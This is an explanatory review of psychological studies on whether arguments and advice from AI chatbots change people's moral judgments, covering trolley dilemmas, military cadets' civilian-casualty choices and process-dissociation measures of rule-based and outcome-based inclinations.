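# Which Human Moral Intuitions Give Way Under AI Argument and Which Hold Firm

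## What counts as a moral intuition giving way

A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right or wrong which comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how far argument can change such judgments. They now have a new way to test this with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model can argue either side of almost any question with thousands of people. Researchers have tried questions such as whether to kill one person to save five, whether people should be free to sell a kidney, which party's policy to back, and whether to tell the truth when a lie pays. People change their minds much more easily on some of these questions than on others. This matters outside psychology too, because some moral judgments, such as that torture is wrong, help keep people safe.

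### The judgments at issue

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad attached, and without any awareness of having searched for or weighed evidence. The paper opens with an invented story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that the pair did wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, then remember that the pair used contraception and came to no emotional harm. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is.

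An intuition of this kind can be mistaken. In the 1950s many white Americans felt, just as immediately, that interracial marriage was wrong. Haidt offers the theory to describe how people judge, not to endorse their judgments, and cites Baron's work on the disastrous consequences that moral intuitions can have in public policy and public health. Intuitions that give way under argument may be mistaken, but so may those that hold firm, so persuasion experiments can measure how firmly people hold a judgment but not whether they should hold it.

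Some intuitions concern deontological constraints, which are rules against doing something, such as killing an innocent person, even when doing it would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses a case called Transplant, where five people will die without new organs, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and taking his. Someone who thinks the surgeon must not kill the patient, even to save five others, accepts a constraint. If they think the surgeon should do it, they are making a utilitarian judgment, which means judging that the act with the best overall outcome is right.

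Moral constraints can be stricter or looser. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Catholic position, that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, with the view that a constraint always has weight but one may break it when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. A person with the looser view can approve of one killing in an extreme case and still hold the constraint, so a questionnaire with a single dilemma will not show whether they have given it up.

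A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, add that a community treats such a value as infinitely important, so even comparing it with ordinary goods gives offence. Parents who would not sell a child at any price, and who take the offer as an insult, hold a sacred value. Such a sale would be a taboo trade-off, the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary good. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that people's actual choices may not match what they say, which matters when a study only asks people what they would refuse.

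A partisan attitude is a view of a candidate, party or policy that is tied to party loyalty, such as a voter's support for a tariff she would have opposed if the other party had proposed it. Such attitudes can be lukewarm or carry moral conviction, the sense that the issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste. An article in Scientific American mentions people who would not vote against their party for any inducement, and for them the vote has become something like a sacred value.

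Last, a protective norm is a widely shared moral rule whose acceptance restrains serious harm. Examples include the bans on torture and on killing civilians. This label depends on the rule's effect, so the same rule can fall under several headings. The ban on torture is a deontological constraint for many people and a sacred value for some, and it is also a protective norm because it shields people who might otherwise be tortured.

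### Two accounts of what argument can do

In Haidt's social intuitionist account, intuitions cause moral judgments. Reasoning mostly comes later, when someone asks for a justification and the person responds like a lawyer building a case for a client. Argument can still change minds, but mainly when one person triggers a new intuition in another. People can also reason their way to a judgment against their own intuition, though Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. When the intuition is strong, the person may end up with a "dual attitude", stating the reasoned view while still holding the old intuition. This suggests that logical argument from an AI will do little to change a reaction like the one to Julie and Mark. A vivid case, or an invitation to imagine being the victim, should work better, and any argument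 should be more persuasive to people who had no strong feeling to begin with.

In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproving of killing one person to save several others, while controlled, deliberate thinking drives characteristically utilitarian ones, such as approving of it. The theory could support opposite predictions about AI argument. If argument makes people deliberate, it should push them towards utilitarian judgments and away from deontological ones. But one could also argue that judgments reached through deliberation are easier to undo with more deliberation, in which case utilitarian judgments should be easier to overturn.

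Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, followed the second line of reasoning and also drew on Haidt. They used two dilemmas in which sacrificing one person stops a runaway trolley from killing five, and predicted that counterarguments from ChatGPT would reverse more judgments in the less emotional one. They found no significant difference. As they point out, this does not refute Greene, whose theory is mainly about how people form a first judgment and may not extend to how they revise it.

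Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, also challenged the theory, arguing that the supposed evidence for deliberate utilitarian reasoning probably reflects a different sort of moral deliberation, one in serious tension with utilitarianism. If utilitarian answers need mental effort, giving people a memory task while they decide should make those answers rarer. Some experiments have found that it does, though *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* treats the matter as an ongoing debate. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reported on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, roughly the opposite of what the simple version of the theory implies. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, has accepted that the dilemmas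 do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintains, mostly on evidence from people with brain lesions, that the dilemmas engage two distinct processes, and concludes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported that a strong argument in defence of sibling incest persuaded people more than a weak one, but only if they had time to reflect. That would count against Haidt's scepticism about argument. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two repetitions of the experiment with larger samples of Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of reflection had a detectable effect. Among 717, a strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those who had time to think. Haidt's scepticism therefore seems justified, at least for this intuition.

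### Five meanings of changing someone's mind

"Changed her mind" can mean at least five things: a shift on a rating scale, a reversed judgment, a change that lasts for weeks, a change that extends to cases nobody discussed, or a change in behavior. A person's rating can shift without any of the other four happening.

Suppose a survey asks Ines how acceptable it would be for the police to torture a suspect who knows where a bomb is, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). She answers 1. After a chatbot spends ten minutes making the case for torture, she answers 3. A study that compares average ratings will count this two-point shift as persuasion.

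Ines still disapproved, though. A judgment reversal is a change from approving an act to disapproving of it, or the other way round, and she never crossed the midpoint. When the researchers wrote to her three weeks later, she answered 1 again, so none of her change had persisted. On the day of the conversation she also gave a 1 to torturing a kidnapper, which the chatbot had not brought up, so the change had not spread to that case. Her conduct stayed the same too, as she kept up her monthly donation to a group that campaigns against torture.

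We cannot tell from the rating alone why she answered 3. She may have been polite, or felt she should concede something to an argument she could not answer. She may have had a real doubt that later faded. Or she may have had a dual attitude of the kind Haidt describes, in which case the 3 expressed her reasoned view and her intuition never changed.

The measures can also give different results in less obvious ways. Tamura and colleagues used a six-point scale without a midpoint, on which 1 to 3 meant that the sacrifice was inappropriate and 4 to 6 that it was appropriate. A participant who moved from 3 to 4 had therefore reversed, while one who moved twice as far, from 6 to 4, had not, so they recorded the size of each change as well as the reversals.

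Lasting change is possible, at least for beliefs about facts. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites work by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. But a conspiracy theory is usually a claim that evidence could disprove, and it is not obvious that moral judgments would behave the same way.

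For protective norms, it probably matters most whether a change in judgment spreads to other cases and affects what people do. Ines would have conceded little by accepting torture only in the bomb case. She would have conceded far more if she had started to see torture as an ordinary police method and voted accordingly, even if her rating of the bomb case had moved by the same amount.

### Argument, advice, incentives and social pressure

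An argument gives the listener reasons to weigh, while advice gives a verdict that the listener may accept because of who gives it. In an example from Landes and colleagues, people believe a prominent physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter, without checking. A friend who says that a certain mountain bike would be a terrible purchase lacks that authority, but can point out that the buyer only wants to ride five flat, paved miles to work, so that she sees the mistake for herself. Chatbots often give a verdict and reasons together, so a change of view may partly be moral deference, which means adopting a judgment because an adviser holds it, without being convinced by the reasons.

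Incentives can change what someone chooses without changing their moral judgment. Ines might say that torture is fine if she is paid a thousand euros, yet still think it just as wrong afterwards. With sacred values, offering money can even backfire. According to Scientific American, people tend to recoil when someone offers them cash to give one up. A refused payment therefore doesn't show that an argument would have failed too.

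Social pressure can change a person's moral judgment even when no reasons are given. In Haidt's model, people move towards a moral judgment simply because friends, allies or acquaintances have made it. Sometimes this changes only what they say aloud, but in many cases it also changes what they privately think. The influence may be weaker when an AI is arguing, because most chatbots are nobody's ally in the ordinary sense, but it does not vanish. If a chatbot says that most people now accept torture in emergencies, any effect of its message could come entirely from that claim rather than from the argument around it.

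### Effect sizes and control groups

Researchers use different scales, and a two-point move means one thing on a seven-point scale and another on a hundred-point scale. Cohen's d gets around this. It is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

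In a study by Tamura and colleagues, for example, participants rated the persuasiveness of ChatGPT's counterarguments on a five-point scale, averaging 3.53 in one dilemma and 3.35 in the other. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by the ratings' standard deviation of about 1.3 gives an effect size (d) of roughly 0.14. The published figure is 0.15; the same people rated both dilemmas, so there is more than one reasonable choice of standard deviation. By convention, psychologists often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If an argument has an effect of 0.2 and answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who heard it will score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

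The same d can result from very different changes. An average shift of half a point could come from one in ten participants moving by five points, which would mean a few real conversions, or from half of them moving by one point each, which might not involve any.

The comparison also needs a randomly assigned control group that answers the same questions without hearing the argument, because people's moral ratings change even when nobody argues with them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with no argument in between. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back. The rate of reversal ran from 8% in the Transplant case to 20% in the least stable dilemma. The reversals were large, averaging more than three and a half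 points out of a possible six.

Few of these changes look like the result of reflection. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round, and found that ratings that had shifted once had about three times the odds of shifting again, compared with ratings that had not. Participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it accounted for only about 17% of the shifts. The rest could be real wavering or measurement error, which the study could not fully separate.

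Suppose a chatbot had argued with these same people between the two rounds, and there was no control group. About one judgment in seven would have reversed anyway, and we would have wrongly credited the chatbot. This problem affects averages less because random moves up and down tend to cancel out, whereas they add up in a count of reversals. A control group is therefore most important when a study reports the share of people who "switched sides".

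The choice of control group also matters. Researchers can measure an argument's effect by comparing participants who read it with a group that hears no argument, and can test whether it matters that an AI wrote it by adding a group that reads a human-written argument. Tamura and colleagues gave every participant a ChatGPT counterargument, so they had neither control group, and they advise caution about attributing the changes they saw to the AI in particular.

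## Killing one to save five: arguments in the trolley dilemmas

Two stories about a runaway trolley have become a standard test of whether people accept a constraint against killing. In the switch dilemma, the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get out of the way, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Each act kills one person and saves five, yet most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

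The size of this gap depends on the wording and on who answers. Of the 130 people Tamura and colleagues tested, 65% at first approved of the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 27% in the footbridge dilemma. The gap was wider in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial of 3,793 adults in the UK and the US by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company. Its results imply that about 85% of people without AI help approved of switching and about 14% approved of pushing.

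The two cases differ in at least two ways that might explain the gap. Pushing uses the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect. Pushing also involves physical contact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, separated these differences with a third case, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), people rated pushing at 5.3 on average, dropping at 4.5 and switching at 3.7. Physical contact seems to account for about half of the gap, and using a person as a means for much of the rest.

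### The order of the stories

Long before chatbots, psychologists could change people's answers to the switch dilemma without any argument, by presenting another dilemma first. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) describes an experiment in which 94% of people approved of switching when they judged it first, but 78% did when they had just judged the footbridge case. Approval of pushing barely changed, from 46% when it came first to 48% when it came second. In an older experiment, people who first considered two ways of killing a healthy person to save five patients rated their agreement with switching at an average of 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with 2.9 among people who judged switching first. The order made little difference to people's views of the two medical killings.

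Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that the order of the dilemmas affects judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just condemned a different act. People who have just said that pushing is wrong tend to say the same of switching, but people who have just approved of switching are no more likely to approve of pushing.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample of 1,418 academics, 497 of whom had graduate degrees in philosophy, shows that the effect is not entirely one-way. People who had just judged pushing or dropping rated switching worse, at an average of 4.2 instead of 3.2 (d = 0.62). People who had just judged switching rated pushing slightly less bad, at 5.2 instead of 5.5 (d = 0.18), so the footbridge judgment moved less than a third as far.

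The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had already found this with a different sample in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies confirmed it. Specialists in ethics did no better. 26% of them gave the two cases the same rating when switching came first, and 56% did when pushing or dropping came first. Half of the participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds and consider how they would respond to other versions of the story. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them just as much.

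On this evidence, one would expect a chatbot to have some success changing people's judgments about the switch dilemma and much less about the footbridge. Haidt's account and a simple reading of Greene's theory suggest the same, because the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of flipping a switch.

### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports the first of the AI experiments, run within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 the researchers asked the chatbot, in several different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers varied, and they kept three that favoured the sacrifice and three that opposed it. A week later they showed each of their American participants one of the six answers, together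 with either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from an unspecified "moral advisor", then asked everyone for a judgment.

In both dilemmas, people who read advice in favour of the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read advice against it. In the footbridge dilemma, most people agreed with whichever advice they read. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

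Afterwards, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and many of them were probably right. But when Krügel and colleagues worked out what each person claimed they would have answered on their own, these answers still leaned towards the advice that person had read. The advice each person read was chosen at random, so the groups should have started out with similar views, and some of the people who denied being influenced must have been wrong. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have judged the same way without advice.

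The experiment has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say at the end who had advised them and what the advice was. This rule, which they had announced in advance, suits a study of advice that people have taken in, but it probably overstates the effect on people who skim. They also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so the results do not show directly how far each kind of advice moved people. Since most people reject pushing when they get no advice, a majority in favour of it suggests that the advice to sacrifice had an effect. However, these participants had not stated a judgment before they were advised, and a stated judgment may be harder to change.

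### Counterarguments to a first answer

Tamura and colleagues tested this with 56 younger adults, whose average age was 21, and 74 older adults, whose average age was 74. Everyone took an IQ test on the first day. On the second day they read each dilemma aloud, rated the sacrifice on the six-point scale, and said how confident they were in the judgment and how difficult they had found it. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) generating an argument for the opposite conclusion, and rated the sacrifice again. Because the arguments were recorded, everyone who had given the same kind of first answer to a dilemma saw the same text.

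About a third of participants changed sides in each dilemma:

| | Younger adults (56) | Older adults (74) | Everyone (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 13 (23.21%) | 29 (39.19%) | 42 (32.31%) |
| Footbridge | 18 (32.14%) | 30 (40.54%) | 48 (36.92%) |

There were slightly more reversals in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .34). If the footbridge intuition resisted argument better, there should have been fewer. A sample of 130 is too small to show that the two dilemmas are equally easy to shift. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, a rough estimate of the difference ranges from 7 percentage points fewer reversals in the footbridge dilemma to 16 points more. The footbridge intuition could therefore still be slightly more resistant, but not by as much as the order effects had suggested. Among the younger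 adults, ratings moved further in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma (p = .05).

Tamura and colleagues suggest that people in both dilemmas may have accepted any counterargument that seemed good enough. Alternatively, a strong argument for pushing could have offset an intuition against it that was harder to change, since ChatGPT's texts appealed to different considerations in each dilemma and in each direction. Participants rated the arguments in the two dilemmas as about equally persuasive, which is some evidence against this explanation, but people who have just changed their minds may well rate an argument highly because they changed their minds.

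The kinds of people who reversed differed between the two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, older adults had about 4.6 times the odds of reversing as younger adults after adjusting for the other factors, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 1.4 to 15.5). People who were less confident in their first answer reversed more often, as did those who had found the judgment difficult. Older adults were on average more confident than younger ones, so low confidence cannot explain why they reversed more often.

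In the footbridge dilemma, age made no clear difference once the analysis took account of IQ, but the odds of reversing fell by nearly half for every ten extra IQ points. Difficulty mattered here too, but the link with confidence was weaker and just short of significance. Among the older adults, those who reversed had scored lower on nine of the ten parts of the IQ test. The younger adults showed no such pattern, but their scores varied much less, so a pattern would have been hard to detect. Trust in AI did not predict reversals in either dilemma, and neither did having used a chatbot before, which only 9 of the 74 older adults had done.

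One explanation is that older people with less mental capacity to spare found it tiring to keep defending their first answer against a fluent argument. This would fit Haidt's comparison of reasoning to a lawyer defending a client, since people who tire of defending a judgment are more likely to give it up. But Tamura and colleagues also warn that they cannot tell whether participants were unduly persuaded, conformed, or responded sensibly to a good reason. None of their older participants showed signs of dementia, and the group's average IQ was 116, so the study provides little evidence about people with serious cognitive decline.

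### How many people came to accept pushing

The 48 footbridge reversals include changes in both directions, so we cannot tell how many people gave up their objection to pushing. At first, 95 participants rejected pushing and 35 approved of it, and ChatGPT then argued for the opposite of each person's answer. Tamura and colleagues do not break the reversals down by first answer, and their description of the supplement, which lists the prompts and counterarguments, does not mention such a breakdown.

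The totals do set limits, however. Suppose that all 35 people who had approved of pushing changed their minds. They would account for 35 of the 48 reversals, and the other 13 must then have come from people who had rejected it. If none of the 35 changed their minds, all 48 reversals came from people who had rejected pushing:

lowest: 48 − 35 = 13, and 13 ÷ 95 ≈ 14%

highest: 48 ÷ 95 ≈ 51%

Somewhere between 14% and 51% of the 95 people who first rejected pushing came to accept it, though both ends of this range are unlikely. If the two groups reversed at the same rate, about 35 of the 95 (37%) did so.

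The published test statistics imply that 18 younger and 17 older adults approved of pushing at first. Since 18 younger adults reversed their judgment, it is possible that all of them withdrew their approval and that no younger adult came to accept pushing. Of the 57 older adults who had rejected pushing, between 13 and 30 must have come to accept it.

In the switch dilemma, 84 people at first approved of switching and 46 did not, so all 42 reversals could have come from either group. This weakens the comparison between the dilemmas, because we don't know whether an objection to pushing is harder to argue away than approval of switching. The data are on Figshare, an online repository, so a reanalysis should be able to show how many reversals came from each group.

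Some of these people would also have changed sides without hearing an argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed sides without one in 14% of their ratings within about a week, which matches the lowest possible figure for pushing. Tamura's participants had much less time to change their minds between their two ratings, but they may have guessed that the experimenters hoped to see a change. Without control groups, we cannot tell how much of the change the arguments caused, or whether it mattered that they came from an AI.

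People who come to accept pushing might care less about the rule against killing or more about the five lives. Researchers could not tell which by counting reversals, even with a full set of controls, but they can study the difference with process dissociation, a method that estimates rule-based and outcome-based inclinations separately.

### A chatbot that asked questions

BIT did include a group without AI. In August 2025 its researchers randomly assigned people to answer the dilemmas alone, with an optional chatbot, with a chatbot they had to message at least once, or with a chatbot they had to message and that asked questions instead of giving answers. All three chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. None had instructions to argue against the participant, so the study didn't test deliberate persuasion, only the effect of having a chatbot's help.

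Only the chatbot that asked questions significantly narrowed the gap in approval between the two dilemmas. BIT's regression implies that approval of pushing rose from about 14% to about 27%, while approval of switching hardly changed. BIT's researchers suggest that the questions led people to notice how similar the cases are. However, the regression appears to use only the first dilemma each person saw, and if so, most people had no second case to compare it with. Reflection alone can't easily explain the result either, because the academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study judged pushing slightly more harshly when they had to reflect. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's questions hinted at an answer.

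The effect may not be real. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the survey, compared with 65% of those who had to talk to the chatbot that asked questions. Those who gave up differed from those who stayed, and BIT warns that in the worst case this could shrink or even reverse some of its results, including those on the trolley problem.

### Advice to military cadets

The trolley dilemmas offer only two options and involve strangers in a situation almost nobody will ever face. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to a real job. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant that helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

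The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die. Their five options ranged from one in which all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived (about 4 million deaths). After a first choice, the cadets read a written recommendation from their assistant to keep total deaths as low as possible, and chose again. They then read a second recommendation from the same assistant, to keep civilian deaths as low as possible, and made a final choice.

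After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice, and the median moved from the second option, which spared most civilians, to the third, an even balance. The robot changed the choices of 20 of 41 cadets and the human adviser those of 10 of 21. These rates are nearly the same, but with only 21 people in the human group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Many cadets rejected the advice, and others followed it only partly. One settled for the next best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

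After the second recommendation, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Fourteen of the 30 ended with a different choice from their first, which Tossell and colleagues describe as a lasting change. But this does not mean that the advice to minimise total deaths had a lasting effect. Among all 62 cadets, 19 finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had, and only one with a choice that protected them less.

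Every cadet read the advice to spare civilians last, so they may have moved back toward sparing civilians because of the norm against killing them, or simply because they followed the most recent recommendation. The reasons they gave fit the first explanation, since more of them mentioned protecting civilians after the second recommendation than after the first, and some added that soldiers had signed up for the risk. A second group that received the recommendations in reverse order would have helped to separate the two explanations. If those cadets had ended up willing to sacrifice more civilians than at the start, the norm would look much weaker than it does here.

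## Chatbots built to argue for rules or for outcomes

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that help show whether a chatbot weakens people's rules or makes outcomes count for more. They instructed GPT-4o to act as either a rule chatbot, which argued from moral rules, or an outcome chatbot, which argued from overall results. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. They preregistered both experiments and measured the effects with process dissociation.

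### How process dissociation works

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates the problem with counting approvals with the example of people with strong psychopathic traits, who approve of sacrificing one person to save several more often than other people do. This is probably because they mind causing harm less, rather than because they care more about saving lives.

Process dissociation, which began in memory research, gets around this by adding a second kind of dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a pair of dilemmas about a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving. In the first version, an old woman is standing where the car would go. A rule against harming people forbids swerving, but swerving would save more lives, so the dilemma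 is incongruent. In the second version, a group of children is standing there. Swerving would now break the rule and also do more harm, so the dilemma is congruent.

Participants judge several such pairs, and researchers work out what share of the harmful acts each person rejects in each kind of dilemma. They then assume that the person decides by outcomes in a share U of cases. In the remaining cases, she rejects the harmful act because of the rule with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. In a congruent dilemma, either route leads her to reject the act, whereas in an incongruent one only the rule does:

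P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts in congruent dilemmas and 60% in incongruent ones has a U of 0.30 and a D of about 0.86 (0.60 ÷ 0.70).

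U and D are not opposite ends of one scale. Ludwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the average correlation between them was only 0.10. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013), which first applied the method to moral dilemmas, also found that each could be changed separately. A distracting mental task lowered U but not D, and encouraging empathy raised D but not U.

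It is less clear what D measures. According to Ludwig and colleagues, D can reflect an emotional aversion to causing harm, but also deliberate thought about moral principles. So if D rises after a conversation with a chatbot, the person's intuition may have grown stronger, or she may just have learned a good argument for the rule.

U also has a problem, because researchers have to decide which answer counts as utilitarian. *Social class and moral judgment* describes a dilemma in which a young woman with no income asks a surgeon for an abortion, and treats it as congruent on the assumption that utilitarians would tend to object. Participants who approve of the abortion because they think it is best for everyone would get a lower U.

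### What the two chatbots changed

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with their chatbot for two or three exchanges before giving a verdict. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone again.

The average scores below appear to be in standard deviations, with 0 as the average across all participants and rounds, because D could not otherwise be negative.

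| | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chatbot: D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule chatbot: U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome chatbot: D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome chatbot: U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 and did not significantly change the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in D and d = 0.98 in U, both large effects by the usual convention.

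The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. The outcome chatbot again raised U (d = 0.67 relative to the control group) and did not significantly change D. The rule chatbot raised D (d = 0.77), but this time it also lowered U (d = −0.75).

U may have fallen partly because of how it is calculated. It is the rejection rate in congruent dilemmas minus the rate in incongruent ones. People usually reject most of the harmful acts in congruent dilemmas to begin with, so a chatbot that argues against harm can raise the incongruent rate more than the congruent rate, which shrinks U. A person whom the chatbot persuaded to reject all 20 acts would have a D of 1 and a U of 0, even if she still cared a great deal about outcomes.

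The method also can't calculate D for people who always choose the better outcome, because their U is 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across the two experiments. The outcome chatbot may have influenced some of them more than anyone else, but excluding five people out of about 400 can't have changed the results much.

### More sacrifices approved with D unchanged

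Since the outcome chatbot hardly moved D, it is tempting to conclude that the constraint against harming people held firm. But D only describes what people do when outcomes have not already decided the matter. The person who rejected 90% of the acts in congruent dilemmas and 60% in incongruent ones had a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.86. Suppose that a conversation raises her U to 0.50 and leaves her D exactly where it was. Her rejections in incongruent dilemmas then fall to:

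(1 − 0.50) × 0.86 = 0.43

She used to reject six sacrifices in ten, and now she accepts nearly six in ten.

A change of this size is realistic. *Social class and moral judgment* reports a German survey of 2,515 people in which the standard deviation of U was 0.26. If Lyu's participants varied about as much, the outcome chatbot raised their U by 0.2 to 0.3, so they almost certainly approved of more sacrifices than before.

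Incongruent dilemmas are the real test of a deontological constraint, and there the constraint gave way. Process dissociation suggests this was probably because people gave more weight to outcomes, and the same may be true of those who changed their minds about the footbridge in Tamura's study. This helps explain the change, but for protecting potential victims, the verdicts matter more than D.

It is also uncertain whether D stayed the same. In the second experiment, D was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the outcome chatbot's group than in the control group, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 lower to 0.2 higher. These data are consistent with a modest weakening of the rule.

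The average may also hide larger changes in both directions, with some people abandoning the rule and others holding to it more firmly, because D varied more among people who had talked to the outcome chatbot (a standard deviation of 1.20, compared with 0.81 in the control group). However, the wider spread may partly be noise, since D becomes less precise as U gets higher. Someone who rejects all ten acts in the congruent dilemmas and two in the incongruent ones has a U of 0.8 and a D of 1. If she changes one verdict of each kind, so that she rejects nine and one, her U is still 0.8 but her D drops to 0.5.

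### Two weeks later

At the follow-up, the rule chatbot's group had kept about 72% of its rise in D, and the outcome chatbot's group had kept about 81% of its rise in U. The groups still differed by d = 0.53 in D and d = 0.73 in U.

Lyu and colleagues found a significant decline in D between the conversation and the follow-up (p = .017) but not in U (p = .116), and concluded that how long the influence lasts depends on the type of inclination. The evidence for this is weak. They did not test whether the two declines differed, and the declines were similar (0.23 for D and 0.16 for U). A rough estimate from the published tests puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.3, so U could actually fade faster than D.

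They also say the lasting effects suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". The follow-up gives this some support, because participants answered alone, with no chatbot to agree with, and politeness towards a chatbot is unlikely to last two weeks. But the participants were answering the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed. A participant might remember deciding that the driver should swerve, and repeat that answer without having changed her general outlook.

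People seem to settle into their answers when they see the same dilemmas repeatedly. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, where nobody argued with the participants, the correlation between ratings was 0.66 from the first round to the second and 0.74 from the second to the third. But most changes of mind in that study did not last, whereas Lyu's two groups still differed clearly after two weeks, so the conversations must have left some trace. The follow-up would have needed dilemmas the participants had not seen before to show whether that trace was a new moral outlook or a memory of 20 verdicts.

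The first experiment also had no control group of people who answered the dilemmas three times without a chatbot, so we cannot say exactly how much each chatbot contributed. Repetition alone cannot explain why two randomly assigned groups ended up so far apart. D stayed roughly level in the group with the outcome chatbot, which suggests that repetition has little effect on D, unless that chatbot was lowering D while repetition raised it.

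### Respect for a rule or reluctance to act

In all 20 dilemmas, obeying the rule means doing nothing. A high D may therefore come from respect for the rule, from a general reluctance to act, or from both. Gawronski and Ng consider this a major disadvantage of process dissociation. They describe a version of the footbridge dilemma in which the man is already about to fall in front of the trolley, and a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. If he falls, his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Someone who respects the rule should refuse to push the man in the original case but should grab his arm in this one, whereas someone who simply prefers not to intervene will do nothing in either.

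The CNI model, an alternative to process dissociation, uses dilemmas of both sorts. It is named for the three things it estimates: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each scenario has four versions, in which a norm either forbids or requires the act, and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the harms. In one scenario, a hospital director has a patient with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director could give her a drug that would stop the virus spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director could take her out of quarantine for treatment that would save her life. The virus is deadly to other people in one version of each pair and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

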